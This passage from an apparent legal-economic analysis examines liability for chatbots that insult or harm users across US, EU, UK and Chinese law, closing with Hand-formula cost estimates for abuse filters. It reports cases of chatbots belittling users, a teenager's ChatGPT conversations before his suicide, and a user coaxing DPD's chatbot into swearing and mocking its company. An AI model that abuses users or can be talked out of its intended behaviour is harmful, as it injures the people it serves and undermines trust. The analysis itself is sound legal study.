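The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), calls the app "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product" but makes no product-liability claim. Its five counts concern unfair and deceptive practices, children's data (two counts), privacy and unjust enrichment, so the attorney general does not have to prove that the app made a particular person ill. The state seeks court orders, restitution and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. A user who wants damages for an illness still has to sue separately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*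 (2026) confirms that the company is now bankrupt, so the user may struggle to collect any damages.

### Where a single insult drops out of product liability

Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law covers.

The Hangzhou Internet Court refused to treat a general chatbot as a product, while Judge Conway accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets her ruling as covering defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects claimants' lawyers to keep arguing that software is a product (*Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

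The woman in test case B should therefore base her claim on the chatbot's design rather than its words. The provider may have had no check for weeks of hostile replies, or no way for her to report them. It will answer that the words hurt her, and that words are not a product. Goldman considers Conway's distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is stronger here than in Garcia's case, because a lawyer can describe a missing age check without quoting any conversation, while a tendency to belittle people is visible only in the chatbot's replies. However, courts exclude books and films from product liability largely to protect authors' ideas, and no author chose to tell this woman that she was tiresome.

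In a design defect claim, some American courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An ordinary consumer would not expect a companion app to tell them night after night that their friends are right to avoid them. Other courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. An injured user could propose a monitor that detects sustained contempt, or Lu and colleagues' technique for keeping models close to their assistant persona, if she has evidence that the technique reduces belittling.

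Tencent's word "anomaly" suggests another argument, that an insult is a manufacturing defect. A product has such a defect if it departs from its intended design, like the one bottle in a batch that explodes, and American law makes the manufacturer liable even if it took every possible care. An insult also departs from what the provider intended. But all users have the same model, and its replies are designed to vary, so a court would probably still ask whether the design was reasonable.

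**Failure to warn.** A company can also be liable for not warning users about a danger. Conway allowed Garcia's claim because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. In Florida, a claimant who didn't read the existing warnings, or who already knew of the danger, loses on causation. The woman might say that she would never have confided in an app that warned of belittling replies, but her claim could fail for harm after the first week because by then she knew what the app was like.

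The man's claim in test case A fails for lack of damage, if it has not failed already. Even if the spreadsheet assistant was a defective product, an evening's annoyance is not an injury. The man in test case C has hurt feelings but no illness. The shop owner in test case D lost money, but product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to their property, not lost sales alone.

In America, the woman might lose a claim for severe depression without bodily injury that she would have won if she had hurt herself. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* distinguishes bodily harm from emotional harm, and many states limit compensation for emotional harm that the defendant did not intend. Florida generally requires that the emotional harm result from a physical impact, with some exceptions. Garcia did not face the same obstacle because her son had died.

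### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) addresses several of these problems. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product expressly includes software. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, mention AI systems and make clear that software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

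The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a provider could argue that insulting replies are information too. The courts will have to decide, but a chatbot generates its replies while it runs, whereas the text of an e-book is a finished work that the publisher supplies, so the replies are better evidence of how the software behaves.

Damage under the directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, this means harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or medical treatment. Diagnosed depression should qualify, but an evening of annoyance still does not, nor does the shop owner's lost business.

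A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release and the needs of the people it is meant for. A provider that markets a companion chatbot to lonely people should therefore expect a court to require more safety from it than from a spreadsheet assistant. The provider also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if it came from software or updates still under the provider's control. The maker of a defective component, which could include the underlying model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

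The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in three ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- If she proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
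- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. In most cases it can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict that defence. The defence would be hard to use for abusive output, because language models are well known to produce it.

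The starting date may cause disputes because chatbots change constantly. A companion app released in 2025 falls under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software. But a substantial modification can make it a new product for this purpose. Replacing the underlying model might count as substantial, but slightly adjusting the app's tone probably would not.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the product directive doesn't cover, such as the shop owner in test case D, who has to rely on each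 country's ordinary rules for proving fault and causation.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the illness

Sewell's therapist did not know that he was using Character.AI and thought social media was to blame. If the woman in test case B never mentions the app to her doctor, the doctor may likewise record her job or a recent bereavement as the cause. A dated record of the conversations would help her show that her symptoms followed the abuse, but not that the abuse caused them, because people who are already lonely and unhappy may be more likely to talk to a companion chatbot every night.

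In a similar dispute in California, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Xin and colleagues, OpenAI answers that he had had serious suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information on other websites and had broken the terms of use. The parents' complaint, which relies on OpenAI's own monitoring, alleges that the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that risk signals rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025.

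If those figures are right, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the danger. They are weaker evidence of causation, because the number of flags would rise whether ChatGPT was making him worse or he was getting worse for other reasons.

Courts usually begin by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Statistics can help if researchers have compared otherwise similar people who did and did not experience the abuse. Suppose the rate of depression among belittled users were *R* times the rate among the others. On simple assumptions, the share of the belittled users' depression that the abuse caused would be

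1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 1.5, the share is one third, so the abuse is probably not to blame in an average case. If *R* is 3, the share is two thirds. A civil court normally requires a probability above one half, which corresponds to an *R* above 2. These figures are only a starting point, because the woman's own history could make it much more or less likely than average that the abuse caused her injury.

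A user's earlier illness doesn't defeat her claim. Under the eggshell-skull rule in English and American law, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have suffered less. But the defendant pays only for the harm its conduct added. If she already saw a therapist once a month and the abuse made her need weekly sessions for a year, the provider would owe her for about 40 extra sessions, not all 52.

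The provider might also argue that her condition triggered the abuse, since models can drift from their assistant persona when users disclose emotional troubles. This is a poor excuse if the provider sells the chatbot as a companion for people who want to talk about their feelings.

If a victim dies by suicide, the defendant may argue that the victim's own act broke the chain of causation. The House of Lords rejected that argument in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). A man had become severely depressed after an accident at work and killed himself almost six years later. His employer had admitted responsibility for the accident and the depression, and the judges held that the suicide was a consequence of both.

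### Laws written for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, lets users sue companion-chatbot providers directly. Xin and colleagues explain that anyone who suffers an actual injury because a provider broke this law can ask for a court order, legal costs and damages. The damages are the user's actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum would help people who cannot put a figure on their loss, but it applies only when a provider breaches a duty in the statute.

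None of those duties prohibits demeaning the user. A provider must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. It must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and it must publish details of that protocol. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The user who emailed Character.AI's help centre might have had a claim if a chatbot had encouraged suicide in California in 2026, but the user whom a chatbot allegedly called "a whale" would have had no claim for the name-calling alone.

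New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Providers must tell every user, adult or child, that they are talking to a machine, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. However, only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. Xin and colleagues report that an earlier version relied on private lawsuits, and that fear of excessive litigation was an important reason for the change.

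China made the opposite choice from California: its 2026 Companion Measures ban verbal abuse of users but give them no right to compensation.

### The companion's user in each legal system

In **China**, the woman in test case B should claim for injury to her health under the ordinary fault rule. She can recover her treatment costs and lost income (Article 1179). To obtain damages for distress, she must also show serious mental harm, and a diagnosis of depression is good evidence of it. To prove fault, she can rely on her chat history, the Hangzhou court's higher expectations of companion services, and any breach of the 2026 Companion Measures.

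In the **United States**, she can plead negligence and defective design, as Garcia did, but the limits on compensation for emotional harm may defeat both claims. SB 243 helps her only if the provider broke one of the specific duties it imposes. Suppose she told the chatbot that she wanted to die, and the provider had no protocol for referring her to a crisis service. She would have a claim under SB 243 if she could show that this failure harmed her. She probably would not have one if the chatbot only belittled her and she never mentioned suicide.

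In **England**, her diagnosis would increase the damages for harassment. It also makes a negligence claim possible, since a recognised psychiatric illness counts as an injury in English law. She would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care and should have foreseen the illness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products and covers injury to a person's mental condition, but it applies to goods, and an app used over the internet probably doesn't qualify.

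Germany will offer her the best combination of legal options if the new EU rules cover her app. She could claim under section 823(1) for negligent injury to her health, and separately under product liability without proving negligence. Because her health was injured, she could seek compensation for pain and suffering without meeting the stricter test for infringements of the general right of personality. She could also ask the court to order the provider to disclose its monitoring records and other users' complaints.

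The provider would still dispute causation, and it could ask the court to reduce the user's damages because she kept returning to an app that was hurting her. That argument is reasonable against someone who carried on out of curiosity, but weaker against a lonely woman if the provider designed the app to make her come back every night.

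## What do consumer law and the user's contract add?

Most of the claims so far depend on fault, an audience or a serious injury, and the man in test case A may be unable to show any of them. But he has a contract with the provider, because he accepted its terms when he opened his account. He may also be a consumer, meaning someone who uses goods or services for private purposes. Consumer law gives consumers rights that a company can't remove through its terms, including, in China, the right not to be insulted.

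### China's ban on insulting consumers

Article 27 of China's Consumer Rights Protection Law forbids businesses to insult or slander consumers, search their bodies or belongings, or restrict their freedom. Article 14 gives consumers a right to have their dignity respected when they buy or use goods or receive services. Neither article mentions the victim's reputation, so a consumer doesn't need to show that anyone else saw the insult.

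The drafters evidently had shops in mind, where staff might accuse a customer of theft and search her bag. A provider could argue that Article 27 therefore covers people who insult customers and not software that malfunctions. But the article addresses the business itself, so it shouldn't matter that no employee typed the insult. If an insult has to be intentional, though, as Cheng argues for the Civil Code, the provider can still use its usual defence that it didn't intend one. The user would do better to rely on Article 14, since a company can fail to respect a customer's dignity without meaning to.

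Consumer law adds little in court. Its remedies (Article 50) largely match those in the Civil Code, and damages for distress again require serious mental harm (Article 51).

The law adds more through official enforcement. Under Article 56, the authorities can order a business that infringes consumers' dignity to correct its conduct. They can also warn it, confiscate its unlawful gains and fine it up to ten times those gains. If it gained nothing, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan (about US$75,000). A provider gains nothing when its chatbot tells someone to get lost, so this maximum would normally apply. It is two and a half times the highest fine in the 2026 Companion Measures and isn't confined to companion chatbots. In serious cases the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They must also publish the penalties they impose.

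If another law or regulation sets the penalty, that penalty applies instead of Article 56's. But the two sets of AI measures rank too low to displace Article 56, so a regulator could use it to impose the fine that the 2023 Interim Measures lack. No authority appears to have done this, and a regulator would still have to decide that one rude reply infringes the user's dignity.

Consumers can easily complain to the authorities, who have seven working days to deal with the complaint and tell them the result (Article 46). The national and provincial consumer associations can also sue over conduct that harms many consumers (Article 47). This would be useful if a chatbot had insulted thousands of people, but none badly enough to make an individual lawsuit worthwhile.

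Article 55 could help the woman in test case B. If a business knowingly supplies a defective service and seriously damages someone's health, the victim can claim punitive damages of up to twice her losses on top of compensation. The article covers services as well as goods, so it wouldn't matter that the Hangzhou court refused to call a chatbot a product. She would have to prove that the provider knew of the defect, and the provider would dispute whether belittling replies are a defect.

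### Is the user of a free chatbot a consumer?

The Consumer Rights Protection Law covers people who buy or use goods, or receive services, for their everyday needs (Article 2). The article does not require them to pay, which matters because most chatbot users pay nothing. *AI Charges, Are You Buying?* reported in May 2026 that several Chinese assistants were introducing paid memberships for functions such as agents, while ordinary chat stayed free.

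The State Council's *Implementation Regulations* (2024), which fill in details of the law, require businesses to keep consumers and their property safe even when they supply goods or services free, "in the form of reward, gift, trial, or in other forms". A user can cite this as evidence that the law covers free services. A provider can reply that the government extended only the safety duties to free services, not the duty to respect dignity. The user has the better argument, because the regulations could hardly impose consumer duties towards people who aren't consumers.

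The user's purpose is a more serious obstacle to a consumer law claim than the price. Jianghan was probably a consumer if his emoji feature was a hobby, but not if he was coding for a living. The man in test case A is a consumer if the spreadsheet holds his household budget, but probably not if he made it for work. The shop owner in test case D wanted a card for her customers, so she falls outside Chinese, EU and British consumer law and has to rely on ordinary contract and tort law.

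### Distress from a broken contract

Article 996 of the Civil Code lets people claim damages for distress when they sue for breach of contract, if the breach injured their personality rights and caused serious mental harm. A large advantage of suing in contract is that, under Article 577, a party that breaks a contract must generally compensate the other side whether or not it was at fault. Liang lost under the fault rule that applied to his tort claim.

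The user still has to show that the provider broke a promise. Providers seldom promise in their terms that a chatbot will be polite, but Article 509 adds duties that follow from good faith and the contract's nature and purpose. A court could easily find that a company selling an assistant must not let it abuse the customer, much as the New York court did for the streetcar passenger in *Gillespie*.

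A Chinese court may hold the provider of a free chatbot to a lower standard of care. Someone who handles another person's affairs without payment is liable only for intent or gross negligence (Article 929), and courts can apply the rules for one type of contract to a similar type that the code doesn't mention. If a court applied Article 929 to free chatbots, the user would have a weaker claim in contract than in tort, where ordinary negligence is enough.

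The woman in test case B has suffered the serious harm that Article 996 requires. She would have to choose between contract and tort, and in contract she can recover only losses that the provider could have foreseen when she signed up (Article 584). A company that sells companionship to lonely people would struggle to argue that their distress was unforeseeable. Contract may be her better choice if she pays for the app, because she could avoid arguing over what the provider should have tested and filtered. If she uses it free, tort is probably the better choice.

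### Does an abusive chatbot conform to the contract?

The EU's Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) has applied since January 2022. It covers consumers who pay for a digital service and those who provide personal data instead, unless the company uses that data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. A free chatbot whose provider also uses conversations to train models or sell advertising therefore falls under the directive.

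Article 8 requires a service to have the qualities that are normal for its type and that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements. Users of an office assistant reasonably expect it not to call them idiots. The provider will argue that an occasional insult is normal because all language models occasionally misbehave. This reasoning works well for factual mistakes, which every chatbot makes, but less well for abuse. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, chatbots never replied in anger, even when users had tried to demean them, which suggests that politeness is normal.

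A court would also have to decide whether to judge the single reply or the whole service. One insult among thousands of useful answers might not make the service defective, but several weeks of belittling would. If the provider supplies the service continuously, it has to prove that the service conformed to the contract (Article 12), which is fair to an insulted user because the provider holds the logs.

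The consumer normally has to let the company fix the problem first. If it doesn't, or if the fault is serious enough, the consumer can have the price reduced or end the contract. The reduction must be proportionate to the loss in value. If the consumer pays *P* for a service that is worth *V* when it works properly and *W* with the fault, the reduction is

*P*(1 − *W*/*V*).

Suppose the man in test case A pays €20 a month and the insult makes that month's service worth 5% less to him. His price reduction would be €1. If he pays nothing, *P* is zero, so he gets no reduction.

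Termination is slightly more useful. A paying consumer can't end the contract over a minor fault, but a user who provides only data can, so he could end it over a single insult. He could also just delete the app, but if he formally ends the contract, the company must generally stop using content he uploaded or created. The GDPR governs any personal data in that content.

The directive leaves damages to national law. German contract law presumes that a company that broke its contract was at fault, so the woman in test case B would not have to prove negligence if she could show that the app failed to conform. She could also claim in contract for pain and suffering if the breach injured her health.

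British consumers have fewer rights on free services. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, but only if the consumer paid for it or it came with something they paid for. Personal data does not count as payment. A subscriber can ask the provider to repair the defect and, if that fails, to reduce the price, possibly to nothing. If a court treats the chatbot as a service rather than digital content, the provider must use reasonable care and skill, and the subscriber has to show that it failed to meet that standard.

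English courts rarely award damages for distress caused by a breach of contract. They make an exception when an important purpose of the contract was to provide pleasure or peace of mind, as in *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), where a customer recovered damages for his disappointment with a bad skiing holiday. A contract for a paid companion chatbot fits that exception well, unlike one for a spreadsheet assistant.

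The EU and the United Kingdom also ban aggressive commercial practices, and courts must consider abusive language when deciding whether a practice is aggressive. The practice must also significantly impair consumers' freedom to choose and be likely to lead them to a decision about a purchase or contract that they would not otherwise have made. Telling a user to get lost is a weaker case, because it mostly makes him leave, which the provider doesn't want. A companion chatbot would be a much clearer case if it told a subscriber, whenever she tried to cancel, that nobody else would put up with her. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for such practices without going to court, which is a far greater threat to a large provider than 500,000 yuan.

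### Unfair and deceptive practices in America

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An insult doesn't mislead anyone, so a deception case would have to rest on what the company said about its product. For instance, the company might have advertised the chatbot as a caring companion while knowing that it belittled people.

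In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception in its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, the law firm Steptoe explains, consumers are presumed to expect accuracy from AI unless a company tells them otherwise, so a company that deliberately steers its model towards some other, undisclosed aim is probably deceiving them. The FTC's announcement (2026) concentrates on ideological aims. The FTC also argues in the draft that federal law may override state laws that require such steering.

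The draft would probably not cover the insult in test case A. It distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, which result from the technology's limits (Inside Privacy, 2026). Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls the distinction "a sensible limiting principle" and wants the FTC to expand it. An unprovoked insult is more like a hallucination than steering, and a provider that called it an anomaly, as Tencent did, would be describing the kind of failure the draft excuses. The result would be different if a company secretly tuned its chatbot to provoke users because quarrels kept them talking. The FTC's examples are mostly political, but its reasoning applies to any hidden objective that conflicts with what users expect.

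The draft also creates a small risk for companies with polite chatbots. If a user asks for an honest opinion of his poem and the developer has trained the model to be gentle, the company has arguably put kindness ahead of accuracy. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them. A company can still prevent abuse without making its chatbot flatter people, because the chatbot can tell a user that his code is bad without calling him stupid. The FTC took comments on the draft until 31 July, and even a final statement would not bind the courts.

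A practice can also be unfair without misleading anyone if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough, although a small harm to a great many people can be. The argument for unfairness is stronger in test case B because the woman became ill, but the provider would argue that she could have avoided the injury by closing the app.

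Consumers can bring their own claims under similar state laws. Many of these laws require a financial loss. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows a private lawsuit only if the claimant lost money or property. A subscriber might meet that test by showing that he would not have paid if he had known about the abuse, but a free user usually can't meet it.

### What the terms of service can exclude

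Providers use their terms to limit all these claims. In its American terms of December 2024, OpenAI warned that output might be "offensive" and did not represent the company's views. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. It also required most disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, unless the user opted out within 30 days.

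The Chinese developer Zhipu warned in the June 2024 user agreement for its model platform that output might cause users discomfort even after automatic filtering. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2026) go further and require customers to agree that they "bear full responsibility for all consequences" of their use. Those terms cover Tencent's international cloud services, not its chatbot Yuanbao.

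A warning that a chatbot may produce offensive output gives a European provider limited protection. Under the Digital Content Directive, a company can supply less than consumers would normally expect only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. A sentence in terms of service that the user accepted with one click does not meet that test.

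Warnings carry more weight in China, where the Hangzhou court counted them in the provider's favour, but they can't undo a company's marketing. Chambers describes a case from Huaihua, in Hunan province, about an electric car with automatic emergency braking. The buyer had relied on the seller's marketing, but the system had substantial limits. Although the manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, the court held that it did not meet consumers' reasonable expectations of safety. The case concerned physical danger from a product, so it is only an analogy. Still, a provider that advertises a warm and patient companion should not rely on a warning in its terms to excuse weeks of contemptuous replies.

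Caps on damages hardly affect the man in test case A, who has lost nothing, but a $100 cap could stop the woman in test case B from recovering almost all of her treatment costs. In China, Article 26 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law voids standard terms that unfairly reduce a business's liability, and Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any exclusion of liability for personal injury. British law likewise prevents a business from limiting its liability to consumers for personal injury caused by negligence. American courts enforce caps more readily, but in California a company cannot limit its liability for wilful injury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025. To use that rule, the woman would have to prove that someone at the company meant to harm her or knowingly let the abuse continue.

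Arbitration clauses matter most when each claim is small. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration over one rude reply, so a class action, in which many users sue together, might be the only practical way to recover anything. The US Supreme Court decided in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that companies can require consumers to arbitrate individually. In the United Kingdom, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. Zhipu's agreement instead sends disputes to the courts where Zhipu is based. A Chinese consumer can have such a choice of court set aside if the business did not reasonably draw attention to it.

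Users sometimes get a chatbot's terms changed without going to court. *Tencent Grants Users More Rights in Latest Chatbot T&Cs* (Lv, 2025) reports that Tencent revised the user agreement for its chatbot Yuanbao in March 2025 after a controversy over who owned the chatbot's output.

### When a business runs a chatbot on another company's model

A customer who talks to a chatbot on an airline's website usually doesn't know who trained the model, and has no contract with that company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

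The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

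The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information that Moffatt had relied on, whereas an insulted customer hasn't relied on anything. The ruling still helps such a customer because it rejects the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. A business that buys its chatbot from a supplier can therefore expect customers to hold it responsible for what the chatbot tells them.

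In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a parcel using the delivery company DPD's chatbot. When it couldn't help, he got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. It also criticised DPD. The company blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Beauchamp had little to sue over because he had asked for the rudeness, as in test case C, and it was aimed mostly at the company. If the chatbot had insulted him, he might also have lacked a contract claim, because a parcel's recipient usually has a contract with the shop and not with the delivery company.

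The business that pays the customer will want to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's terms may prevent this. Under Zhipu's 2024 agreement, a business that offers a service based on Zhipu's model takes on all responsibility towards its users. It must check the output, monitor for problems and act on unlawful content that it finds or that Zhipu reports. It also promises to do all it can to keep Zhipu free of lawsuits and losses over the business's use of the model, and to bear the liability in Zhipu's place, much like an indemnity. If a business has fine-tuned the model and blames Zhipu for a loss, it must prove that its own changes did not cause the loss.

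MiniMax's *End User Licence Agreement* similarly describes the developer as only a neutral provider of technical services. Baidu used almost the same description in the case brought by the lawyer Li Xiaoliang, and lost. Such clauses bind the business that agreed to them but not the insulted user, who can still sue the developer in tort. If the user wins, the developer can ask the business to pay under the contract.

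A provider that downloads an open model may have even less protection. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which offers software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the author's liability. If Tencent ran its own copy of R1 in its Yuanbao chatbot and the model insulted a user, the licence would give Tencent no warranty to enforce against DeepSeek. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Content Directive lets a company that is liable to a consumer seek redress from whoever caused the fault earlier in the supply chain, but national law determines how.

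Some developers indemnify their business customers, but usually against copyright claims. A small company that puts a licensed chatbot on its website should therefore assume it will bear the cost of an insult, even if the developer's training caused it. Before signing, the company can ask the developer to share its test results on abusive output and to accept a duty to fix reported faults. A large customer may get both, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms.

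## How does the threat of liability change what a provider spends on safety?

A provider can make insults rarer by testing its chatbot for longer, filtering its replies or choosing a better-behaved model, all of which cost money. A provider that cares only about profit will take a precaution when it costs less than the liability and lost business it prevents. Economists have used this reasoning since the 1970s to compare liability rules. Their results depend heavily on how many injured people make claims, and hardly anyone makes one over a rude reply.

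### The Hand formula

The best-known test for carelessness comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the ropes. One barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from nearby tugs that had pumps.

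Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended. He considered the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*.

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and crews were moving barges in a hurry. But he added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the owner did not have to prevent every accident at any cost.

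Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use, which usually compares the cost of an extra precaution with the *reduction* in expected loss. If a filter catches nine insults in ten, the economists' test would compare its cost with 90% of the expected harm.

### Care and level of activity

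Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

and the best level of care, *x*\*, makes this total as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses *x*\*. Under fault liability, a court that sets the standard at *x*\* makes the company pay for the harm only if it spends less. The company again chooses *x*\*, because that is the cheapest way to escape liability.

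In this simple model, the provider therefore takes the same care under either rule. Strict liability requires the court only to measure the harm, while fault liability also requires it to work out how much each precaution costs and how well it works. Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

The second difference is in how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, a point Shavell (1980) first developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. For a chatbot provider, this includes the number of conversations and whether to offer a companion or a roast at all. A strictly liable company expands until the benefit of one more conversation equals the cost of care plus the expected remaining harm, *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*. Under fault liability, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it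 expands until the benefit is only *x*\*. It therefore does too much of the activity, and the excess matters more when the remaining harm is large.

### An illustrative filter

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot and one in ten million contains an abusive reply. That makes ten insults a day, or 3,650 a year. If each does harm worth 1,000 yuan (about US$150), the annual loss is 3.65 million yuan. A filter that removes 90% of the insults would cost the provider 2 million yuan a year. It would prevent harm worth 3.285 million yuan, leaving society 1.285 million yuan better off, so a provider that doesn't run it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

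Now suppose only 1% of insulted users file a claim and each receives 1,000 yuan under strict liability. The filter would save the provider 32,850 yuan in damages, so the provider would lose almost 2 million yuan by running it.

To find out what would change its decision, let *r* be the share of victims who claim and *m* the multiple of the harm that courts award. The filter pays for itself if

*r* × *m* × 3,285,000 > 2,000,000, or *r* × *m* > 0.61 (approximately).

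If courts award exactly the harm, about 61% of insulted users have to claim before the company has a financial reason to build the filter. If only 1% claim, courts have to award at least about 61 times the harm, or 61,000 yuan for each insult. When a company pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it should pay for, Shavell would multiply damages by 1/*q*, which is 100 here. A multiple of 61 is enough for this filter but not for a similar one costing 3 million yuan, which would still be worth building for society.

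Few courts would award 61,000 yuan for a rude sentence, and such awards would encourage people to provoke the chatbot. They would also increase honest claims, and if 10% of victims claimed, a multiple of about six would be enough. But China caps punitive damages for consumers at three times the loss, including ordinary compensation. In test case A, a multiple would not help, because the man is unlikely to receive any damages to multiply.

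Shavell explains why people don't bring small claims even when the threat of a lawsuit would do a lot of good. In his example, an accident that causes harm of 100 is certain unless the company spends 1 on care, which reduces the probability to 1%. Suing costs the victim 200, so nobody sues, the company takes no care, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the company would spend the 1, and the expected cost to society would be only 4, including legal costs. But a victim decides whether to sue after the accident, when it is too late to prevent it.

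A provider also has to pay lawyers and staff to deal with a claim. The filter in the example would prevent about 33 claims a year, so it pays for itself if each claim costs about 61,000 yuan in total. A contested American lawsuit can easily cost more than that even if the provider wins. Providers may therefore take more care to avoid legal fees than to avoid damages, at least where users can get to court.

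Lost business may matter more than either. Even without any liability, the filter pays for itself if each insult costs the provider about 609 yuan in future profit. That is a lot to lose from one user of a free chatbot, but a widely shared screenshot can also put off people who were never insulted.

In Shavell's model, customers who know how risky each company's product is can choose a safer one, so liability isn't needed. If customers know only the average risk, a company can't charge more for being safer, and without liability it takes no care. Chatbot users are much closer to the second situation. They notice when a chatbot insults them, but they can't tell whether a competitor's chatbot does so once in ten million conversations or once in a hundred million.

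The filter would leave 365 insults a year in 36.5 billion conversations. The remaining harm would average 0.00001 yuan per conversation, far too little to affect how many conversations a provider should offer. Shavell's activity argument therefore gives almost no reason to impose strict liability for occasional rudeness by an office assistant. It may give a good reason to impose it for companion chatbots. If belittling made one user in 10,000 ill each year, and each illness cost 200,000 yuan, the harm would average 20 yuan per user a year. That could exceed the provider's profit from a free user.

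### What each rule would be worth to the provider

The table below uses the same invented figures to show how much the filter would save the provider in a year under different rules. It leaves out legal fees and lost business.

| Rule | Assumption | Annual saving from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1% of victims claim | 32,850 yuan |
| Fault liability | 1% claim, and courts judge care correctly | 36,500 yuan |
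| Notice rule | The provider acts promptly on every notice | 0 yuan |
| Fixed damages of US$1,000 | 1% claim under strict liability | About 220,000 yuan |
| Fine | The filter avoids one fine of 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Group action | Every victim recovers under strict liability | 3,285,000 yuan |

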